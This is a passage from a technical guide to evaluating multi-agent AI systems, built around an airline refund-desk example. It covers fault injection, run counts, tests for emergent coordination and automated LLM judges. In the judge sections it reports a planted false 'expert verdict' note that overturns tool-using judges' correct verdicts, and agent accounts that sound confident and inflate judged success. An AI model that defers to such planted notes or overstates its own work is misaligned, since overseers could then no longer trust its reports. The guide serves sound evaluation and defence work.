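| Malformed tool reply | The booking system leaves out whether a flight was used | Asks again or hands the case over | Whether an agent filled the gap with a guess |
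| Silent member | The fare-rules agent stops answering | Waits for a set time, then stops | Waiting time, and whether another agent made the ruling |
| Wrong facts | The intake agent writes "two hours" instead of "four hours" | Compares the note with the booking | Which agents could have noticed, which did, and the final amount |
| Delayed message | News of an earlier €50 refund arrives after the ruling | Corrects the ruling before paying | Times of sending, arrival and payment, and the total run time |

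The two time-outs look identical to the payment agent, but retrying is correct after the first and pays the passenger twice after the second. Each disturbed request also needs undisturbed runs for comparison.

The evaluator should also record whether the fault happened. In Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, 55 of 450 disturbed runs had no fault, some of them because the agent made no tool calls. Excluding those runs changes the fall in the score from 60% to 67%. A fixed fault rate per call makes faults more likely in long tasks. At 20% per call, the chance of at least one fault is 20% in a run with one call and 67% in a run with five. Injecting one chosen fault per run avoids this.

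A team can make the correct payment without having handled the fault. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, the team with two routes succeeded every time, but in 97.2% of the disturbed runs an agent had accepted wrong evidence. The trace therefore has to record what each agent accepted as well as what it sent.

The effect of wrong facts depends on which team member reports them, so the evaluator should test each role in turn. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reports that a team with a faulty solver got 16% of maths problems right. Adding a faulty critic lowered this to 14%, and adding a faulty planner instead lowered it to 2%. With another way of introducing errors, the faulty planner did only slightly more harm than the faulty critic. The models tested are old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

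Tests that delay messages need repeated runs because run times vary even without a delay. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was 6.6 seconds, so a few slow runs account for most of the average. Some of those runs might have been slow anyway.

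Once evaluators know which faults do harm, they can use the same tests to check whether a fix works. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) replayed runs with one tool reply changed. For the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised success after time-outs to 100%, from as little as 30%. When the tool returned outdated data, success stayed at 30% or 40% whatever they tried. Retrying doesn't help if the source returns the same wrong answer.

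### How many runs are enough

Suppose the desk makes no wrong payment in 300 test runs. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no failures in 300 runs, the bound is about 1%, so at 10,000 requests a month the test can't rule out 100 wrong payments. A single failure in those runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, or ten wrong payments a month, the evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. Pan and colleagues stress that such evidence holds only for the configuration that was tested, so the evaluator needs to test the affected parts again after changing the model or a prompt.

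The formula also assumes that each run uses a new request, drawn at random from those the desk will face. Repeating the same request breaks this assumption, because an easy request tends to succeed every time and one with a confusing fare rule tends to fail every time. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3. It had passed each task all three times or failed it all three times, so the second and third runs added no information about how it would do on other tasks.

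If the 300 runs are ten runs each of 30 requests, and each request always has the same outcome, the evaluator has only 30 independent observations. The upper bound is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

Most cases lie in between. With N tasks, m runs of each and a correlation ρ between runs of the same task,

effective number of runs = Nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the desk's success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.5, this gives:

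| Test | Total runs | Effective runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, once each | 100 | 100 | 4.4 points |
| 100 requests, 5 times each | 500 | 167 | 3.4 points |
| 100 requests, 20 times each | 2,000 | 190 | 3.2 points |
| 500 requests, once each | 500 | 500 | 2.0 points |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in every run on almost half of the tasks, and its overall average implies a success rate of about 36% on the rest. That difference alone implies a correlation of more than 0.4, and any differences among the remaining tasks raise it further.

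A simple way to get reliable error bars is to calculate one success rate per task and treat those rates as the data. Zhou and colleagues similarly resampled whole tasks 10,000 times and measured how much the result changed. If several requests use the same fare rule, the evaluator should group them too.

New requests are therefore more useful than repeats for estimating how the desk will do in general. Repeats are still necessary for pass^k, and they help when comparing two versions of the desk on the same requests. Both versions then face the same difficult cases, so much of the remaining uncertainty comes from run-to-run variation, which repeats reduce. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends paired tests for such comparisons, because a change can make some tasks more reliable and others less so while the average stays the same.

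### When variation is harmless

Rabanser and colleagues give brainstorming as a case where consistency is a fault, since a tool that offers the same ideas every time isn't much use. Voting over several attempts also depends on variation, because nine identical answers contain no more information than one. Agents in their study usually chose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. The change in order makes an audit harder but often doesn't affect the result.

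On the refund desk, the amount and the card must be the same in every run. The wording of the message can vary, and so can the order in which the agents look things up, as long as the identity check comes before the payment. The evaluator should decide before the runs which parts have to match, and then measure consistency only on those. If the desk pays €210 in 14 of 20 runs of one request and nothing in the other six, the evaluator should read the fare rule before blaming the agents, because the rule may allow both interpretations.

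## Detecting and validating emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is a group-level pattern that nobody specified and that no agent shows when tested alone. An evaluator who suspects it has to find out separately whether it is real and whether it is acceptable. For example, agents might really develop their own abbreviations for fare rules, which is harmless as long as auditors can read them. A rise in wrong refunds is unacceptable even if an ordinary mistake in a prompt caused it.

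### Ordinary explanations

Many patterns that look emergent have a simpler cause:

| Explanation | Example on the refund desk | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asked for it | All agents call passengers "valued guests" because the prompt does | Read the prompts and shared files, then remove the instruction |
| Each agent would do it alone | Every agent rounds amounts to the nearest €10 | Test one agent by itself |
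| The agents react separately to the same input | Refusals rise everywhere during a storm, because the rules exclude bad weather | Give the same requests to agents that can't communicate |
| The agents imitate their training data | The agents hold a vote, as human committees do | Change the task so that the familiar script no longer fits |
| A person stepped in | An employee edits the agents' notes | Check who wrote each entry |

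Imitation is the hardest of these to rule out. Ruling it out matters for a scientific claim that agents invented something, but less for the airline, which loses the same amount of money whether its agents invented a harmful behaviour or copied it.

### Testing a suspected pattern

Evaluators start looking for emergent behaviour by reading traces without a fixed list of faults, because a list contains only faults that somebody already expected. They should include runs that passed and read all the traces in chronological order, so that gradual changes are easier to notice.

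Suppose the airline now runs 20 copies of the refund desk, each with its own shared file of notes. When a delay is just under three hours, the rules let each copy decide whether to offer a voucher. While reading, the evaluator gets the impression that some copies have become generous and others strict, although all use the same model and prompts.

Each of the 20 copies handled 50 of these borderline requests, and together they offered a voucher in 40% of cases. Their individual voucher rates have a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points. Some spread is expected by chance, since each copy handled only 50 requests.

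To find out how much, the evaluator needs a null model, a version of the data or system without the interaction. Here, software shuffles which copy handled which request and calculates the spread again. Shuffling keeps the total number of vouchers the same but breaks any link between a copy and its decisions. Over 1,000 shuffles, the spread averages about 7 points, and in 12 of them it is 9.4 or more. The p-value is

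p = (12 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.013

The added 1s count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements. If the copies had no habits of their own, a spread this large would occur about 1.3% of the time. That doesn't mean there is a 98.7% chance the habits are real. The test also assumes that the airline assigns requests to copies at random. If one copy gets most of the passengers from a particular airport, the evaluator should shuffle only within each airport.

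Other patterns need other null models:

- **Shuffled partners:** if two agents seem to adapt to each other, the evaluator pairs each one's messages with those of a partner from another run.
- **Shifted times:** if agents seem to act in step, moving one agent's record by a few days keeps its own rhythm but breaks the alignment.
- **No communication:** the evaluator runs the real agents on the same requests with messages and shared files switched off.

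The result is weaker if the evaluator also tested other patterns. With 20 independent patterns, none of them real, the chance that at least one has a p-value of 0.013 or lower is 1 − 0.987²⁰, or 23%. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this gives a threshold of 0.0025, which the voucher pattern would not meet. Tests are hard to count after open-ended reading, because the evaluator has informally considered and dropped many patterns. It is better to look for patterns in one month's traces and test the most important one on the next month's.

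A low p-value still doesn't identify the cause, so the evaluator should intervene by swapping the notes files of the most generous and the strictest copy. If the notes create the habits, the habits should move with the files. If the habits stay with the original copies, the two copies probably differ in some other way, such as software version. Finally, the evaluator repeats the test with other models, prompts and numbers of copies to see how general the pattern is.

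### Coordination without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies null models to a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't see each other's numbers and don't know how many other agents there are. Ten identical numbers add up to a multiple of ten, so the agents can't reach a target of 137 by all choosing the same number.

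Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first had plain instructions, the second gave every agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of the measures of coordination was

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X₁₀,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)]

V is how far the total is from the target, X is how far one agent's number is from an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information, the measure used earlier for split information. A positive S means the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents' separate numbers do when their contributions are added up. A second measure takes two agents at a time and calculates how much information their current numbers provide about their next ones only when considered together.

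Riedl built the main null model by rearranging blocks of rounds 200 times, and repeated the key tests with 1,000 shuffles. Other checks swapped numbers between agents within a round or used simulated agents that follow a fixed search rule and can't coordinate.

On the measure for pairs, 32% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected by chance. On the first measure, only 3.5% did. The evidence on that measure comes from pooling all 600 groups, whose values tend to be slightly higher than the null model's. Pooling can detect a weak effect, but it also picks up any small error in the null model, because the same error recurs in every group.

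The choice of null model made a large difference in one check, which sorted the agents' numbers into three levels instead of two. After Riedl removed steady trends over time, the measure for pairs found coordination in the first two conditions but not in the third. The comparison with the simulated agents, which Riedl considers the stricter test, found coordination only in the third (p = 0.025). An evaluator who had run only one of the two tests would have been much too confident.

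The prompt in the third condition also included an instruction to consider what roles the other agents might be playing and to complement the group. The tendency to take different roles was therefore partly prompted, although nobody decided which agent should guess high or low. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions, so more coordination did not clearly make the groups better at the game. Results were broadly similar for three of the four other models tested, but the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to coordinate.

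### Conventions and collective bias

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied how groups settle on a shared word. In each interaction, two agents chosen at random from 24 each pick one of ten letters. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and the prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger group.

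With all four models tested, populations of agents came to agree on a single letter, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A. This choice was not emergent, because a single agent without memory already preferred A.

When choosing between Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 70B picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is not significantly different from half. They picked M 48.7% of the time in the second interaction and 56.3% in the third, and the population then tended towards M. The bias comes from how agents respond to their history. Agents that played M and then Q, and met the opposite letter each time, returned to M in 84.8% of cases, while those that played Q and then M, and also met the opposite letter each time, returned to Q in only 45.1%.

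Tests of single agents can detect this bias if the agents have realistic histories, but not if their memories are empty. On the refund desk, the evaluator should therefore test agents that have notes and past messages, as well as agents starting on fresh cases.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In some Llama 3.1 populations, the weaker convention collapsed without any such agents.

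Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, including some from the original study, and asked what the setup resembled. Most of the answers identified a coordination game and correctly gave repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Many also predicted that all players would end up making the same choice.

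In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models treated the game as one against a single partner. If agents had simply kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Memorisation also doesn't explain why a small minority can overturn a convention, or why a given convention prevails in one model but not in another.

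The objection that agents may be repeating patterns from their training data is fairly strong against the finding that they reach agreement, since many published papers describe the same result. It is weak against the finding of collective bias, because no textbook predicts that M will beat Q in Llama populations. In general, a pattern is better evidence of emergence if the training data could not have suggested it.

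Later work supports the finding that groups can differ from their members. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) ran a similar game with four models and eleven pairs of words. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it. For "her" and "his", two models settled on one word and two on the other, although their single agents started out almost the same. The research team overlaps with that of the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication.

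A different group, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. One agent at a time sees what all the others think and then states its own opinion. The chance that it picks the first opinion closely follows

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias. If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent picks the first opinion 60% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 6% of the time when 90% of the group holds the second opinion. The group can therefore get stuck with an opinion that its members would not choose if they started evenly split. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs had values of β and h that make this possible.

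In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a population of 50. The population changed its opinion and kept the new one after the 35 had left. Thirty-five is not a small number relative to 50, although they describe such attacks as needing small numbers of agents. They use "misaligned" to mean that a group holds the opposite of its usual opinion, which isn't necessarily harmful. Their agents also see the whole group's opinions, whereas Flint Ashery and colleagues reserve "emergence" in the strict sense for patterns that arise from purely local interactions.

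### The Moltbook archive

Laboratory games give the evaluator control but are much simpler than most real deployments. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offered data on a much larger group. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, March 2026) analysed about three weeks of the site's archive, covering 90,704 active agents and 2.73 million interactions.

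Yee and Koh looked for cooperation in 60,045 technical threads. They counted a thread as collaborative if it had at least three agents, five comments and one technical keyword, and lasted at least 30 minutes. Only 164 qualified. They compared each of these with up to five single-participant threads from the same forum with a similar number of comments. The collaborative threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower for quality, and only 11 of them reached the threshold for success.

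This looks like strong evidence that cooperation failed, but it depends on the quality score:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| The thread contains code | 0.30 |
| Comment quality, estimated from length and emotional tone | 0.30 |
| The code includes tests | 0.20 |
| The code is valid Python | 0.20 |

Code accounts for 70% of the score. If three agents solved a problem by explaining in plain words that a setting was wrong, their thread could score at most 0.30, below the success threshold of 0.50. A program in another language would lose points even if it worked. No component checks whether the agents solved the problem or used each other's ideas, so the score measures how much a thread looks like a programming answer. Successful collaborative threads averaged 21 participants and unsuccessful ones 9.4, perhaps only because someone is more likely to post code with more participants.

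Another problem with the comparison, which Yee and Koh acknowledge, is that threads that attract several agents for a long time may be about harder problems. Matching threads by length and forum doesn't remove this difference. A controlled test would assign the same problems at random to single agents and groups.

It is also unclear how many of the accounts acted on their own. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have. Anyone could write to the site's database, and Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz as saying that the site had no way to distinguish an AI agent from a person with a script.

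Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use timing to separate autonomous activity from human-influenced activity. Agents on Moltbook normally become active at regular intervals of four hours or more, while people can intervene at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a value above 1 as human-influenced. Four accounts, probably run together, wrote about 32% of the comments in the first part of the data. None of the six most famous trends, which included an invented religion and hostile manifestos, clearly began with an autonomous account.

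The 54.8% is a rough figure. A person can schedule posts regularly, and an agent can post irregularly because of technical trouble. The site was also offline for 44 hours during the period. An agent that posts exactly every four hours would have a value above 1.4 if the outage counted as one of its 21 gaps, so it would appear human-influenced. Neither the content of the posts nor the profiles of the accounts' owners matched the timing classes. Li also says in one passage that human-operated accounts returned first after the restart, and in another that automatic ones did.

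People can steer what agents post without writing the posts themselves. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which owners set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. In interviews for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), users mostly set the material, direction and limits and left the individual posts to the agent. A trend among such agents could be emergent, but an evaluator would first have to read the files to check whether the owners' instructions explain it.

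The best evidence on whether Moltbook's agents influenced each other comes from *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), which used null models. Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents moved towards topics for which they had received upvotes. Shuffling the votes among each agent's posts gave almost the same result as the real votes. They also checked whether agents' posts became more similar to a post they had commented on. To allow for news that everyone was discussing, they compared this with random posts from the same day, and again found hardly any difference. Averages over so many accounts could hide a small group that did cooperate, but they don't support the idea that the whole site had developed a shared culture.

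### Limits for the group

Once a pattern has passed these tests, the evaluator has to decide whether to allow it. Some are useful, such as the spontaneous division of roles in some CooperBench runs. The voucher habits on the refund desk cost little, but two passengers with the same delay get different treatment depending on which copy reads their request, so the airline would probably want to replace the habits with a written rule.

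Before launch, the airline should set limits on results that are unacceptable whatever their cause. These limits have to apply to the group. If the 20 copies normally pay out €40,000 a day in total but each may pay up to €5,000 a day, together they could pay out €100,000 without any copy breaking its limit. A shared daily limit of €60,000 would prevent this. Ordinary software should enforce it, along with rules such as one refund per flight, because agents whose behaviour has drifted in the same way may also all misjudge the limit.

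Other patterns need a monitor that alerts a person. If the desks offer vouchers in about 40% of 1,000 borderline requests a month, the monthly rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so an alarm that goes off below 35% or above 45% would rarely do so by chance. This alarm would miss a split between copies. If half of them offered vouchers 20% of the time and the other half 60%, the average would still be 40%. The airline should also monitor the spread between copies. It can test both alarms by planting misleading notes in a test version of the desk.

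The results of De Marzo and colleagues suggest also testing the group from a bad starting state. The evaluator could fill the shared files with notes that misstate the three-hour rule as two hours, then correct the source of the error and see whether the desks recover. If they don't, the airline needs a way to reset the files, because correcting the source won't be enough.

### Why a small simulation is not enough

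The companion report in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists multi-agent stability among its ten principles for managing agent risks. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources highlights advice from Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* to test in stages, from controlled simulations to monitored pilots.

Stages are necessary because behaviour can change with the number of agents. When Flint and colleagues had GPT-4o agents choose between the words "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% as the population grew. In small groups, a few chance matches at the start can lead the agents to settle on either word. In large groups, these chance effects average out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their history determines the result.

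The preferred word can also change with group size. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A test with five agents would have missed this reversal. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so no standard size is large enough for every case.

Flint and colleagues could study such large populations because their agents were simple. They measured how a model responded to every possible memory, then simulated the population from these measurements without calling the model again. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 full histories. Nobody can list every possible history of a refund agent that reads free text, so the airline has to run the actual desks.

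The airline could start with one copy, then run 3, 10 and 20 on test requests, measuring the same patterns at each size. It could then pilot a few live copies with a low payment limit. A pattern that grows or shrinks with the number of copies is a useful warning, but one that stays the same up to 20 copies doesn't show what would happen with 200. The airline should approve the desk only for the sizes it has tested, and test again before it adds many more copies or lets them share a single file of notes.

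## Building automated graders and correcting them with human labels

Most of the measures described so far require a verdict on each of the refund desk's 10,000 monthly traces, so software has to do most of the grading. Its mistakes can raise or lower the overall score. To estimate by how much, the evaluator has people label a random sample of the same traces, then corrects the score.

### Code first, then a model judge

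Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever code can decide, using a model judge where it can't, and having people mainly check the other graders. On the refund desk, the evaluator should first check the final state, which is the payment recorded in the ledger. Live requests have no correct amount worked out in advance, but code can still catch a second payment for the same flight or a refund above the price of the unused flights.

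The next step is to check the trace against rules, because the ledger can be correct even when an agent has broken a rule. Code can confirm that the identity check came before the payment and that only the payment agent used the payment tool. Each rule should state one condition and allow any sequence of steps that meets it. *MM-tau-p2* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) describes the problem with comparing an agent's tool calls with a fixed list. If the list contains "1+2", an agent that asks the calculator for "2+1" fails. In one run, a customer lost interest in one of two products early on, so the agent never looked it up and failed for skipping that call. Purwar and Choudhary had dropped a comparison of the final databases as redundant, but it would have passed both agents, since neither a calculation nor a lookup changes a record.

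Checks on results can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. According to Anthropic, the score rose to 95% after fixes to the grading and tasks and a switch to a less restrictive harness.

The model judge handles the remaining checks, which are mostly about language. On the refund desk, it would decide whether the passenger's request was ambiguous and whether the desk's reply gives the true reason for the amount.

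### Specifying the judge

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, define a judge by its inputs and outputs. The inputs are the type of evaluation (scoring one item, comparing two or ranking several), the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference. The output is a result, with an explanation and suggestions for improvement if the evaluator wants them. A judge for the desk's replies might look like this:

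| Part | On the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Type | One reply at a time |
| Criterion | The reply gives the true reason for the amount |
| Item | The reply, the ruling and the ledger entry |
| Reference | The fare rule in force on that day |
| Result | Pass, fail or unknown |
| Explanation | The sentence and the part of the rule that decided the verdict |

Anthropic suggests the "unknown" option so that the judge doesn't have to invent an answer when information is missing. The evaluator has to count "unknown" answers separately, and do the same for any output that the software can't read. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one judge sometimes returned malformed output and the software recorded it as "no lie", a default that makes agents look more honest than they are.

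It is also better to give each criterion its own judge. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) uses judges that each answer one yes-or-no question, and combines their answers with a separate set of written rules. All the judges read the same stored version of the business's facts, so two of them can't disagree because one had an old price list. The combining rules also separate the agent's failures from gaps in what the business supplied. For example, if an airline never entered the rule for a new type of ticket, changing the fare-rules agent's prompt won't help.

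Errors accumulate when a verdict combines several answers. If five answers are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time. People therefore have to check the combined verdict as well as the separate answers.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

An ordinary judge has only the evidence the evaluator puts in its prompt, but a judge with tools can open the ledger, run code or search for a document before it decides. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways these judges choose tools. Some follow a fixed rule, such as running code for every maths problem, and others use a tool only when the evidence looks weak. More flexible judges choose each check based on the result of the last one. For example, a judge might look up a payment, find that the money went to an unfamiliar card, and then open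 the booking to see which card the passenger used. Some judges also create new evidence, for example by running a test that the agent never ran. On the refund desk, the judge should have permission to read records but not to change them.

In the November 2026 version of the survey, You and colleagues compared three judges that only reason about the text with five that use tools or work through several checks. In each test, the judge had to pick the better of two answers.

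| Test | TIR-Judge | Four other judges with tools or several checks | Three judges that only reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1% | 52.0% to 87.6% | 80.1% to 86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 50.2% to 66.9% | 70.4% to 73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 44.8% to 51.9% | 64.6% to 67.7% |

TIR-Judge, trained to decide when to run code, did well throughout. The other four scored below all three reasoning judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The judges run on different small models, and some scores come from the original papers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of tools. The judges also have little to look up in these tests, because the prompt already contains both answers. To find out whether ledger access helps, an airline should run the same model with and without it on human-labelled traces.

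A judge can also find the right evidence and then disregard it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four tool-using judges a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached a certain verdict. Depending on the judge and the dataset, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived safely, then failed the run. In 75% of the cases where Claude Opus 4.7 changed a correct verdict, it had first reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. The two Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in runs with more steps, so more investigation didn't protect them.

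A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced these harmful reversals from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note happened to correct, from 30% to 12%. For routine grading, the simplest protection is to leave earlier verdicts, including those from the team's own members, out of the judge's prompt. The note still had about half its effect as a message in the middle of the trace, so a checking agent's "all requirements met" might sway the judge too.

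### How judges go wrong

In March 2026, Purwar and Choudhary found that GPT-4.1, used as a judge, could give opposite verdicts on nearly identical cases. Their customer-service agents sometimes traced a phone problem to a locked SIM card and correctly handed the customer over to human staff, because only staff could unlock it. The judge passed some of these conversations because the agent had found the cause and done all it could, but failed others because the agent had not solved the problem itself. Purwar and Choudhary rewrote the judge's prompt to say that a locked SIM justifies a handover, which resolved two of the split cases but left three. This kind of error affects hard tasks most because they lead to more handovers.

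As a judge, GPT-5 gave pass rates up to 17 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1 did, and it accepted more handovers, including some it should have rejected. Newer judges may be more consistent, but an evaluator can easily check this by having the judge grade the same traces several times and counting how many get differing verdicts. It would also help to have code look up whether the SIM was locked, so that the judge doesn't have to decide whether the reason for a handover was good enough.

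Reliability also depends on what the judge is measuring. In August 2026, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human scores with those of the same two judges on 242 customer-service conversations. These are some of the results for the telecom company, with scores from the first of three annotators:

| Measure | Person | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
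| Efficient use of turns | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Asking needed questions | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Reaching the goal after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Confirming irreversible actions first | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The judges' scores were close to the annotator's on the first two measures but far from them on the last, which is the share of irreversible actions that the agent carried out only after the customer had confirmed them. The annotator thought the agents had almost always asked first, while the judges thought they rarely had. Singh and colleagues take this gap to mean that people are stricter about safety, but a high score on this measure is good, so the annotator was more lenient than the judges. The other two annotators also gave much higher scores than the judges, from 0.79 to 0.90.

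Purwar and Choudhary had treated low safety scores from both judges as evidence of a persistent weakness in the agents. But two judges from the same developer can make the same mistake, and the human scores suggest that these two did. If the system logged each confirmation as a separate event, code could check whether it took place.

Judges may also score poor work highly because the agents describe it well. In the January 2026 version of their survey, You and colleagues note that judges tend to favour wordy answers and to grade responses on how correct they look. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that confident-sounding accounts raised judged success about 20 points above true success. Where possible, the judge should therefore grade what the agents did and what the records show, without seeing the agents' own commentary.

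*BabelJudge* (2026) adds that judges tend to prefer longer traces and miss calls to nonexistent tools or calls with wrong values. It tests judges by damaging a correct trace and checking whether they prefer the original to the damaged copy. The airline could do the same by deleting the identity check from a trace or changing €210 to €240 in the reply.

Judges are also known to favour text that resembles their own output. Brown and colleagues found a possible sign of this in two datasets of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the false note overturned fewer of Sonnet's verdicts than of Opus's. This is weak evidence, since the two models may differ in other ways. A panel of judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *RPRA* (2026) warns of group biases when the members run on similar models. It is safer to use a judge from a different developer than the agents', and to compare its verdicts with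 human ones in any case.

A biased judge can still be useful for comparisons. In the deception study mentioned above, other judges regraded the stored traces. Every judge agreed on the broad comparisons, such as whether agents lied more when told to, but some gave very different rates. The airline might therefore use a judge's raw scores to tell whether a new version of the desk is better, as long as the judge makes similar errors on both versions. To learn what share of requests the desk handles well, the airline needs to correct those scores.

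### A measurement system for business agents

Luo and Gao, who work at Meta, describe how to keep judges and human labels reliable over time. Their September 2026 paper draws on two and a half years of data from agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. The judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation independently, and the reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict. If they agree, the label stands; otherwise, a more experienced reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

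Each disagreement can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a change to the judge. The settled cases also refresh the reference sets that Luo and Gao use to test reviewers, sometimes by placing a case with a known answer in a reviewer's normal queue without telling them. A separate fixed set, labelled to expert standards, tests each new version of the judge.

The judge and the reviewer may agree on a wrong label because both missed the same problem, so the auditors should also sample cases where the two agreed.

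Luo and Gao's main measure is the net detection rate, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If p is the true share of cases with some property, the share that the judge reports is on average

reported share = false-positive rate + net detection rate × p

With a net detection rate of 0.5, a true improvement of 4 points appears as only 2.

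| Audit | Failures of the agent | Gaps in business information |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, first audit | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Judge, last reported audit | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Human reviewers working with the judge, last reported audit | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The judges had been in use for over a year when Luo and Gao first measured them in this way. The scores for the judges' separate parts looked acceptable, but they detected the agent's failures no better than chance, and human reviewers had been making up for this weakness.

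For one agent, the judge alone assessed task completion correctly in 75.6% of cases, people alone in 67.9%, and the two together in 82.1%. For another agent, the figures were 75.0%, 75.0% and 81.7%. Luo and Gao give no margins of error, and they changed guidelines, judges and training during the same period, so the data don't show which change helped.

Monitoring for drift means repeating these measurements on recent conversations. A drop in the net detection rate triggers a check of both the reviewers and the judge. After one such check, the share of failures detected on one product rose from 58% to 80%. Luo and Gao also advise measuring again after any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines, the judge's prompt or the model behind it.

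Late in the study, the reviewers' labels began to match the audit every time. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. If an audit suddenly finds no errors, the evaluator should check whether the auditors still work independently.

### Correcting the judge's score

Prediction-powered inference combines a judge's verdicts on many cases with human labels on a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in the journal Science in 2023. Let f be 1 if the judge passes a case and 0 if it fails it, and let y be the same for people. For any set of cases,

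average of y = average of f − average of (f − y)

The airline has f for all N cases, but y only for the n cases that people labelled. If those n cases are a random sample, they provide an estimate of the last term:

corrected rate = average of f over all N cases − average of (f − y) over the n labelled cases

Suppose the judge passes 88% of the month's 10,000 cases, and people label a random sample of 400 without seeing its verdicts:

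| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 320 | 32 | 352 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Total | 328 | 72 | 400 |

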